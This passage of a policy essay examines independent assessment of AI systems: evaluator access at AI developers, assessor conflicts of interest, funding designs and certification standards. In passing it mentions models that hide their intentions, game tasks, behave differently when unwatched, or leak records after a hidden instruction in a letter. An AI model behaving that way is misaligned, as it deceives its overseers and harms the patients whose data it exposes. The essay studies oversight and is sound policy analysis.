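Critics quickly compared OpenAI's agreements with Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of assessors and that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the terms clearly fell short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees can tell an assessor what it has missed.

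OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. These points are a reasonable defence of a pilot programme, but they don't make the access "employee-like".

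The terms of access can determine what an assessor is able to publish. Under Apollo's rules on conversations, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in May, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but the evidence that would confirm the engineer's account may be in logs that Apollo has no right to see.

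Anthropic's terms come much closer to its pledge, but wide access does not help readers much if the company removes the evidence before publication. On 5 November, in work separate from the embedded programme, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR used employee interviews and internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

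Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that heavy redaction made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was causing the acceleration could help others go faster and so increase the risk. He may be right, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR can at least say when it disagrees with a redaction. It had already done something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), reading an unredacted version of the company's report and assessing the redactions.

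An evaluator that depends on an invitation may also censor itself. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions in writing and redacting the report, according to The Indian Express. An evaluator can feel this pressure even if it takes no money from the developer. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure, because the developer could not respond to a harsh report by keeping the evaluator out.

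### The assessor without a contract

A Kenyan teaching hospital that wants to assess the triage assistant has no evaluator embedded at an AI company in San Francisco and little prospect of placing one there. It could still use what embedded evaluators publish. For example, a finding that a model sometimes hides its intentions would be important to the hospital and almost impossible for it to discover alone.

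The evaluators at OpenAI are looking mainly at whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards catch them, not at whether a nurse's Kiswahili is translated accurately. METR's access at Anthropic also excludes customer data, so even the evaluators with the best view of the developer cannot see what nurses typed or what happened next. The exclusion protects patients and other customers, and the AI Evaluator Forum allows for it, but someone else must then supply the evidence of how the system behaves in use.

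The organisation that uses a system may be unable to supply the data an assessor needs. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud, and between 2013 and 2015 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. The agency relied on outside developers from FAST Enterprises to answer requests for the system's data. Kalkar and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Escher, Banovic and Green, report that when the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely information, which impeded the audits.

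The auditor was a public official examining a public agency in the same state, so the hospital would be in a much weaker position. Even with the clinic's full support, the hospital's director of research could find that the logs are on the European firm's servers, in a format only the firm can read, and that the purchase contract gives nobody else a right to them. One case cannot show how often this happens, but a clinic could easily create the same problem by signing a standard contract.

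### Remedies for refused access

Before it buys, the clinic could negotiate a contract that requires the European firm to name the model version, announce every change, export the logs in a readable form and let an assessor of the clinic's choice test the system. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. A health ministry buying for a hundred clinics would have more, and could refuse to buy from firms that did not agree.

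A contract with the European firm does not bind the Californian developer, so Kalkar and colleagues want laws to require developers to share upstream information with the independent organisations that assess deployed systems. They cite Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act as a partial precedent. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, while protecting trade secrets. The European firm would have a right to information about the model, but the article does not oblige anyone to pass that information on to the clinic or the hospital.

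A developer may reasonably fear that an assessor, especially a small one with weak computer security, will leak what it learns. Kalkar and colleagues would have the body that approves assessors check their security first, and would let sensitive material stay in a controlled environment, sometimes called a data vault. The hospital's researchers might log in to a secure computer, search the developer's records for their test cases and leave with the number of matches but not a copy of the records. An assessor that mishandled the material could lose its approval and face legal action. A controlled environment could also protect patients, since the developer's engineers could examine clinic notes on the hospital's computers without taking the notes to California.

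The results would also need to be sorted by recipient. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the developer and the clinic would each receive the findings relevant to its own system and responsibilities, without the other's confidential information. The assessed company and the body supervising assessors would get the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the assessor examined, the overall result and its limits.

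Kalkar and colleagues want an independent arbitrator to settle the disputes that would remain. Their model is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data held by very large online platforms and search engines. The researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that the data and time they ask for are necessary and proportionate. If the regulator approves and sends the platform a request, the platform has 15 days to seek a change. The only permitted grounds are that it does not have the data or that access would create serious risks to security or confidential information. The platform must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

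The platform does not choose the researchers and cannot simply refuse them access. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer could object to opening its training data to the hospital but would have to offer an alternative, such as searching the data itself for the hospital's 300 case histories and reporting any matches. An arbitrator might accept this alternative for ordinary questions but reject it if the hospital had good reason to doubt the developer's search. Kenya could pass such a rule and apply it to firms that sell to Kenyan clinics, though it would have trouble enforcing a decision against a developer with no business there.

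Even with these remedies, an assessor will sometimes lack information, perhaps because nobody recorded it. Kalkar and colleagues would then let the assessor report "insufficient evidence" as a proper result. The report should separate what passed, what failed and what the assessor could not judge because information was missing. For the triage assistant, the hospital might find that nurses using one version put patients in the right queue, that the assistant misunderstood several local descriptions of a seizure, and that there was too little evidence to say whether either finding would still hold after an update.

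The "insufficient evidence" category is meant to stop companies from avoiding a bad result by withholding evidence. But if buyers treat it as a mild pass, a firm that expects to fail will still have a reason to withhold its logs. The clinic's director could remove that reason, at least for her own clinic, by leaving the assistant switched off until the firm hands over the logs.

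## Whether an assessor paid by the developer can be independent

If the European firm hires a private assessor and hands over its logs, the assessor has the evidence it needs. But the firm wants a favourable certificate and can hire someone else next year.

Some invented figures show how this could influence the result. The firm pays $50,000 a year, so an assessor that expects to keep it as a client for five years would give up $250,000 by refusing the certificate. If the assessor grants a certificate that the triage assistant doesn't deserve, there is a 5 per cent chance of discovery, after which it would lose its licence and future business worth $2 million. The expected cost of leniency is 5 per cent of $2 million, or $100,000, so an assessor that cared only about money would grant the certificate. More generally, leniency pays when *g* > *pL*, where *g* is the gain from keeping the client,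 *p* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the loss that would follow.

Most assessors care about more than money, but competition can make assessments lenient even if every assessor is honest. Two assessors may sincerely disagree about a borderline result. Firms will tend to hire the one that passes more products, and the stricter one will lose business. The harm falls, perhaps years later, on the patients who end up in the wrong queue, who had no say in choosing the assessor.

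Some assessors already seem to feel pressure not to upset the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful about what they say so that companies will invite them back.

### The credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. If someone at an agency thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Scholl argues that the agencies' behaviour was predictable, because an agency that refused to give the top grade would have immediately lost its share of a booming market, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were too small to threaten a firm's survival. The government had certified the agencies, just as it would license AI assessors.

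There is also more direct evidence that money affected ratings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

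Scholl was answering an article in which Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argued that licensed assessors could keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Other defenders of the licensed market argue that private assessors can keep standards current because they are closer to the technology than any government agency, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers article that criticises the idea.

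Freedman and Hadfield (2026) compare licensed assessors with the present arrangement. They point out that the public learned of the July hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them. This is a good argument against leaving developers to assess themselves, since an assessor with some reason to be lenient may still find more than no assessor. But Scholl's objection still stands, because a government could require outside assessment without letting developers choose the assessor.

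The comparison with rating agencies fits the licensed market in the ways that matter most to Scholl. The client would choose and pay the assessor, and other people would bear much of the loss from a bad certificate. The comparison is weaker when someone can check the finding soon afterwards. A credit rating predicts whether borrowers will repay over many years, but a second laboratory could test the same version of the triage assistant on the same 300 case histories a week later. That would make a lenient finding easier to expose, if someone paid for the second test. A finding that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe is much more like a credit rating.

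In another respect, AI assessors may be worse placed than rating agencies to stay independent. The agencies grade thousands of companies and governments, whereas an assessor of the most advanced models has perhaps a dozen possible clients, so losing one it depends on could force it to close. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an assessor can come to rely too heavily on regular contracts with one company.

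### The Gujarat trial

Factory pollution can also be measured by a second person. Duflo and colleagues used such second measurements in Gujarat, India, to test what happens when auditors no longer depend on the factories they audit.

Since 1996, some of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost the auditor around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

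The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
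- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured one reading in five, without telling the plant in advance. The auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

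| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and re-checks in the share of readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, many auditors invented results that would keep a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously clean. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms.

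Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The regulator generally kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The estimate is also sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they thought those readings were genuine.

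Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show which one worked. Auditors under the new rules began reporting noticeably more pollution when the accuracy bonus started, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it was not assigned at random. The researchers also doubt that some of the changes would achieve much alone. An auditor who earned a higher fee but faced no re-checks could simply keep the extra money, and one who faced re-checks but still needed plants to hire it would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. In the earlier calculation, assignment and pooled pay reduce *g*, re-checks raise *p*, and better-paid work raises *L*. A government that adopted only pooled payment for AI assessors would be copying just one part of the package that worked.

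An AI version would require re-checkers to repeat the original test as well as try new ones. A pollutant's concentration can be measured against a legal limit, but two honest assessors could choose different case histories for the triage assistant and reach different results. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. That would suit the deeper audits of AI developers, which take months. The researchers also warn that their trial lasted only two years and that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

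### The breast-implant certificate

Elisabeth Schmitt had breast implants fitted in Germany in December 2008. Their French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP became insolvent. Schmitt, who had the implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

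EU law let the manufacturer choose its notified body. TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. For this class of device, a notified body also had to examine design documents, but it did not have to test the silicone in the implants that left the factory. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

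The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had to be alert, and to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from them. National courts had already disagreed about that. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable to victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had ruled by then rejected such claims.

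The PIP case is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial that who pays assessors affects their work. The Court did not find that TÜV Rheinland had gone easy on PIP to keep its business, and an assessor on a government salary might also have arranged its visits in advance. But an assessor whose clients can leave has little reason to do more than the law requires, especially if the extra work is expensive and annoys clients. In 2017 the EU adopted stricter medical device rules, which require notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years, though manufacturers still choose their notified bodies.

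A certificate for the European firm's quality system could have the same weakness. The firm might have excellent written procedures and still send the clinic a cheaper model than the one its documents describe. An assessor would miss this by reading only the documents, but might catch it by testing the clinic's copy without warning the firm.

### Who could pay instead

The main funding designs differ in who chooses the assessor as well as in who pays.

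| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company contract | The company | Needs no new institution | The assessor has to keep its client happy |
| Philanthropy | Usually donors, but the company decides on access | No fee from the company | Unpredictable, and reflects donors' interests |
| Public money | A government | No client to lose | Taxpayers pay, and budgets follow politics |
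| Compulsory pooled fund | An administrator | Companies pay but can't choose | Needs a law and a trustworthy administrator |
| Compulsory insurance | Could be the insurer | The insurer loses money if the assessor is careless | Overlooks harm that nobody can claim for |

Lawmakers could let developers keep hiring their assessors but limit the resulting conflicts of interest. Before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for the company while also auditing its accounts. American law now bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients, and Kalkar and colleagues would similarly stop AI assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie would also require assessors to rotate. These rules are sensible, but auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite rotation and the threat of decertification. A legal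 requirement of financial independence, like the one in Illinois, may also achieve little if the developer still chooses and pays the assessor.

Philanthropy has funded much of the work so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Assessors funded this way can also still depend on developers. Tech Policy Press reports that METR gets early access to models and free computing credits from the developers it works with, and that developers often deny full access to groups without such relationships. Government funding would avoid the pressure to please a client, unless the government is itself the client.

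Companies could also pay into a shared fund that chooses and pays the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies in 2025. One contribution at the upper end could cover two moderately deep audits a year of each of twelve developers, which might cost $24 million in total. But if the fund were voluntary, a company that disliked the results could stop contributing. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the Board still depends on Meta for more money.

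Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies contribute to the cost of assessments in advance. A separate administrator would collect the money and assign the assessors. Each assessor would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. The company could object to an assessor with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the assessor for completing agreed stages of work, whatever the assessor found. A reserve would fund repeat tests that neither the company nor the original assessor could veto.

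This design also addresses Scholl's complaint that random assignment destroys competition. Assessors would still compete, but to persuade the administrator that their methods were good. The design keeps most of the Gujarat package, including the re-checks. It has no bonus for accuracy, but an assessor whose work failed later quality reviews would get fewer assignments.

Most precedents for a compulsory fund are only partial. Companies listed in the United States must help pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but they still hire the auditors themselves. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its own auditor. Britain's financial regulator comes closer, since it can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. A compulsory fund for AI would be largely an experiment, and companies would have strong reasons to lobby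 over who ran it. It still seems the most promising design for high-stakes assessments, because the companies that profit would pay for them without choosing the assessor, the choice that did so much damage in the rating market.

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have reason to want a strict assessment because its own capital would be at risk. This could work well where injured people can sue and losses are frequent enough to price. An insurer would have much less reason to worry about harm to a Kenyan family that could not realistically sue, or about a catastrophe that would bankrupt every insurer anyway.

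### Colleagues, beliefs and local employers

A pooled fund would not remove ties that have little to do with the fee. Many of the people best able to assess a developer used to work for one. Miles Brundage, who has made much of the case for outside audits, was a policy researcher at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes them, according to Fortune (2026). Former employees know where to look and which explanations to distrust. They may also have friends at the company, or a grievance against it.

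Koivula and Tlaie note that employees who leave an AI company often can't sell their shares until later, so an assessor who recently left one may still own part of the company they are assessing. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who holds such shares directly or has an immediate relative who does. Future jobs are harder to regulate. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may soften a criticism, but a long ban on moving to developers would discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

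Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least some of this bias. But those auditors spent about three days a year at a plant, and an evaluator with a desk in a developer's office is likely to form much closer relationships.

Shared beliefs can bias an assessment even when nobody stands to gain. An assessor who thinks the main danger from AI is a catastrophe may spend nearly all its time on hacking tests and honestly report that it found nothing alarming, without testing whether the assistant understands a Kenyan grandmother. An assessor who expects AI to transform poor clinics may be too forgiving of early mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues admit that such conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones and call for more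 research. In the meantime, they would require assessors to state their value judgements openly and keep records that link each finding to its evidence. Choosing assessors with different views would also help, since one may test what another considers unimportant.

Local assessors can have ties to parties other than the developer. Suppose the clinic belongs to a tea company that employs most people in the district. The company wants to keep the assistant because it shortens queues and gets workers back to the fields. The nurses who could describe its mistakes work for the company, and so do many of their relatives. The nearest teaching hospital treats the company's injured workers under a contract worth far more than the fee it would earn for one assessment. Or suppose the health ministry has bought the assistant for a hundred clinics and also pays the hospital's staff. Even if an independent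 fund paid for the assessment, the staff would know that the ministry could cut the hospital's budget or transfer its director.

Excluding everyone with a local tie would remove most of the people who speak the language and know the patients. A hospital from another district could lead the assessment instead, using local nurses as witnesses and keeping their names from their employer. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and the nurses would need one too. If the local hospital had to lead, doctors from elsewhere could re-mark one case in five, as the engineering colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat. The hospital's staff could then tell the company that the outside doctors would notice if they changed the results.

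## Whether there are standards good enough to certify against

Before doctors from another district can re-grade a hospital's triage cases, someone has to decide what counts as the right queue and how many mistakes are too many. A standard would settle both in advance. Companies can already be certified for how they manage AI, but none of the main AI standards sets a pass mark for a triage assistant.

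### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To be certified, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to CEPA, a think tank. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates, some of which cover only part of the company's AI operations.

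Private certifiers do the audits. By 2025 hundreds of British firms offered some form of AI assurance, and AI developers provided many of these services. BSI (2025), the British standards body, which also sells certification, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, therefore sets rules for the certifiers. Among other things, ISO/IEC (2025) requires that:

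- Each auditor has worked for at least four years in information technology or data protection, has at least one year's experience related to AI systems, and has completed 24 hours of audit training.
- A certifier does not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- Before an audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without it, the audit can't go ahead.

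Accreditors have started to check certifiers against these rules. Canada's accreditor used a draft of the standard to approve its first certifier, according to IAF (2025), an international association of accreditors. BSI (2025) announced its British and Dutch accreditation in November 2025, though BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported the British one only in January. American accreditation followed on 10 March, according to BSI (2026). The British pilot included six other certifiers in its first group and 12 more in its second. UKAS, the British accreditor, observed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

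This is a real chain of certification, but it covers the organisation and not the product. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

Suppose the European firm behind the triage assistant holds such a certificate. An auditor has found that the firm assesses risks before each release, names someone to approve it and logs complaints. The firm's policy might still allow a release that puts 2 per cent of feverish infants in the slowest queue, and the auditor could find that the firm had followed that policy. The Kenyan clinic could earn a certificate too, because the standard also covers organisations that only use AI. Its certificate would show that it had a procedure for checking the assistant, but not what the check found.

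Good procedures presumably help, since a firm that logs complaints is more likely to notice the infants. But the Canadian pilot showed that the standard leaves much unspecified. IAF describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "intentionally general" and recommends that, for riskier uses, certifiers combine it with schemes for particular sectors, as they do in forestry and food safety. Those schemes add testable criteria and sampling rules. A scheme for triage might specify how many patient records to draw from each clinic and how many queue assignment errors to accept.

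### Standards closer to behaviour

Several newer schemes come closer to what an AI system does, but they examine rather different things.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who does the checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| First European standard for the AI Act | A provider's quality management | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | Before sale and after major changes |
| AEF-1 | The conditions under which an outsider evaluates a system | The evaluator, which discloses them | At each evaluation |
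| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour under attack, and the company's controls | An approved auditor and technical testers | Tests at least quarterly, controls yearly |

The European standard, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026, covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the Commission formally recognises it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the matching requirements of the AI Act. CEPA reported in August that the Commission had not yet recognised it.

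So even the first European standard is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a test of triage. The Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". Without a standard that turns this phrase into numbers, a notified body and the European firm could honestly disagree about whether wrongly queuing one infant in fifty meets the requirement.

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which published terms for embedded evaluators in September. It lists minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, with questions about access and conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five for GPT-6 Astra but that it got four, and it had to reduce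 the scope of its assessment.

Readers can use that disclosure to judge how much to rely on the result, which they couldn't do from the score alone. But AEF-1 doesn't require a developer to allow more time, and an evaluator could meet every condition while using a poor test.

Guidance on how to run the tests is only beginning to appear. In July 2026 the government institutes that had tested models in Kiswahili and other languages issued their first best practices for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers automated evaluations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that these often rely on AI judges. Shared methods should make results easier to compare, but evaluators will need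 to use AI judges carefully in Kiswahili, where the judges often disagreed with people about what agents had done.

AIUC-1 is the nearest thing to a product certificate for AI agents. It belongs to AIUC, an American start-up that also insures agents. According to *axigetik*, a sales listing from the consultancy Cabahu, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies against AIUC-1 and so has a reason to praise it, says an auditor reviews the code, configuration and logs of the working product. Testers then send the agent thousands of hostile prompts before it can get a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists certified agents in its public registry.

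These tests could be very useful to a clinic whose assistant can open patient records. They might reveal that a hidden instruction in a referral letter makes the assistant send the records to a stranger, though they would not normally check whether it recognises a seizure from a grandmother's description. The seller also chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to use, and AIUC itself approves the auditors, with no independent accreditor above it. BSI also sells AIUC certification, but its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation covers a different kind of work.

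### Whether certification is premature

Many researchers doubt that the science of evaluation can yet support certificates of behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

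NIST's *Outline* explains that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose not to prescribe particular methods in its draft for an international testing standard because methods were changing too fast. The draft is meant to help people design a suitable test, so two competent laboratories could follow it and design different tests.

The critics' case is strongest when a certificate leads people to drop other safeguards. Suppose a doctor at the clinic re-checks every patient whom the assistant tells to wait. Each year 1,000 patients arrive with danger signs, the assistant wrongly tells ten of them to wait, and the doctor catches nine. A certificate then puts the assistant's error rate at one in a thousand, so the director moves the doctor to other work. If the true rate is still one in a hundred, ten patients a year will wait when they shouldn't, instead of one.

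Investors made a similar mistake with top-rated mortgage securities before 2008. Kalkar and colleagues add that bad findings can spread, because other assessors and lawmakers may build on them. They also fear that a lucrative market will reduce evaluation to checklists, which are cheaper to complete than serious investigations.

Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and is on the other side of the dispute, agrees that it is hard to say whether evaluations are sufficient at any given time, but considers their results among the best evidence available on a model's safety. Mallen also thinks some findings are meaningful. He told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing so for a very long-term goal beyond it.

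Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, make the fullest argument for starting certification now. Developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers could begin by verifying these and making them comparable, then raise the requirements as measurement improves. They point to SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data. It spread because corporate buyers began to insist on it, although no law required it.

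The example shows that a voluntary standard can become widespread, but not that it becomes accurate. Having evidence also doesn't resolve Mallen's doubt, which is about what the evidence predicts. A developer may have a million logs and still not know whether its tests predict what happens in a clinic. The Canadian pilot better supports the idea that standards mature through use, because certifiers there learned that ISO/IEC 42001 was too general only when they tried to apply it.

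The two sides disagree less about narrow claims. An assessor could certify today that one version of the assistant, given 3,000 past cases from named Kenyan clinics, put none of the patients with danger signs in the slowest queue. A triage assistant with three possible answers is also much easier to grade than the general-purpose agents that worry Reuel. But the assessor could not certify that the assistant is "safe for clinics", and a responsible assessor would warn the director, on the certificate itself, not to move the doctor because of it.

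Kalkar and colleagues propose building this distinction into the rules. A standards body would separate the criteria assessors can already measure reliably from those they can't, and phase in further duties as methods improve. An assessor with no validated method for a question would have to say so. This seems the right compromise, provided the certificate lists the unanswered questions on its first page and not in an annex.

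### How assessors could prove their competence

An assessor can follow a test procedure perfectly and still reach a useless result if the procedure measures the wrong thing. Other fields therefore validate a method before they rely on it. The US Food and Drug Administration asks drug companies for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose. The US nuclear regulator expects developers of computer models of reactor accidents to compare the models' predictions with experiments. Kalkar and colleagues want research bodies to validate AI evaluation methods in the same way, and to publish their protocols so that others can repeat the studies.

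Researchers might validate a set of 300 written case histories by testing ten triage assistants on them and then having doctors count each assistant's mistakes in real clinics. If assistants that failed 1 per cent of the histories made mistakes with 2 to 3 per cent of patients, a certifier could allow for the difference. If those assistants' error rates in clinics ranged from 1 to 15 per cent, a certifier could not use the histories to certify an assistant for a clinic, however carefully the assessor applied them. The researchers would have to keep some histories secret, or the next models might learn them in training.

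Once a method works, someone has to check that a particular assessor can use it. Forensic laboratories do this with proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples whose correct answers the organiser knows. For AI, an organiser could prepare copies of the triage assistant with planted faults, such as dropping infants' ages from long entries. The organiser could also mix in sound copies to catch assessors who raise false alarms.

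One such test wouldn't prove much. An assessor that misses a quarter of faults would have about a 6 per cent chance (0.75¹⁰) of finding all ten planted ones. With 30 faults, the chance would fall to about 0.02 per cent. People may also work harder when they know they are being tested, much as a model may behave better under test. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest hiding test cases in the assessor's ordinary work where possible. They also suggest that accredited organisers run the tests under ISO/IEC 17043, an existing international standard.

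So far the blind tests are for models. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) reports that in July 2026 NIST began a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen. The people who can earn an accredited credential mostly do work other than testing models. In August, UKAS accredited PECB, a training and certification company, to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). Someone with that credential may be excellent at auditing a company's procedures without ever having tested a language model.

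That is one reason Kalkar and colleagues would approve assessors only for defined kinds of work. An overseer would first check what it can now, such as technical skill, sector knowledge and written quality procedures, and would require validated methods once these exist. It would then review a random sample of each assessor's finished work, along with high-stakes cases and any that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the assessor would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would bar it from new assignments.

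### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University describe a procedure they built and tried out that an outside assessor could apply to many kinds of AI system. They call it "assurance" because it examines both how an organisation built a system and how the system turned out.

The assessor first finds the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people the system affects. A chart shows who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it in service. The assessor interviews these people using prepared questions and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each aspect of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. For the triage assistant, one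 process grade would depend on whether the firm had studied how nurses sort patients without it. The matching outcome grade would be the lowest possible if the clinic's old way of working was better in every relevant respect.

The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor had too little access to judge.
2. The system falls short of basic expectations.
3. The system meets basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
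4. The system meets best practice.

Two of the researchers tried the procedure on real systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents that a large private firm had already abandoned. From four interviews, they learned that leaders had pushed for the tool to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The second tool, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed, a user, wanted to know how the tool affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

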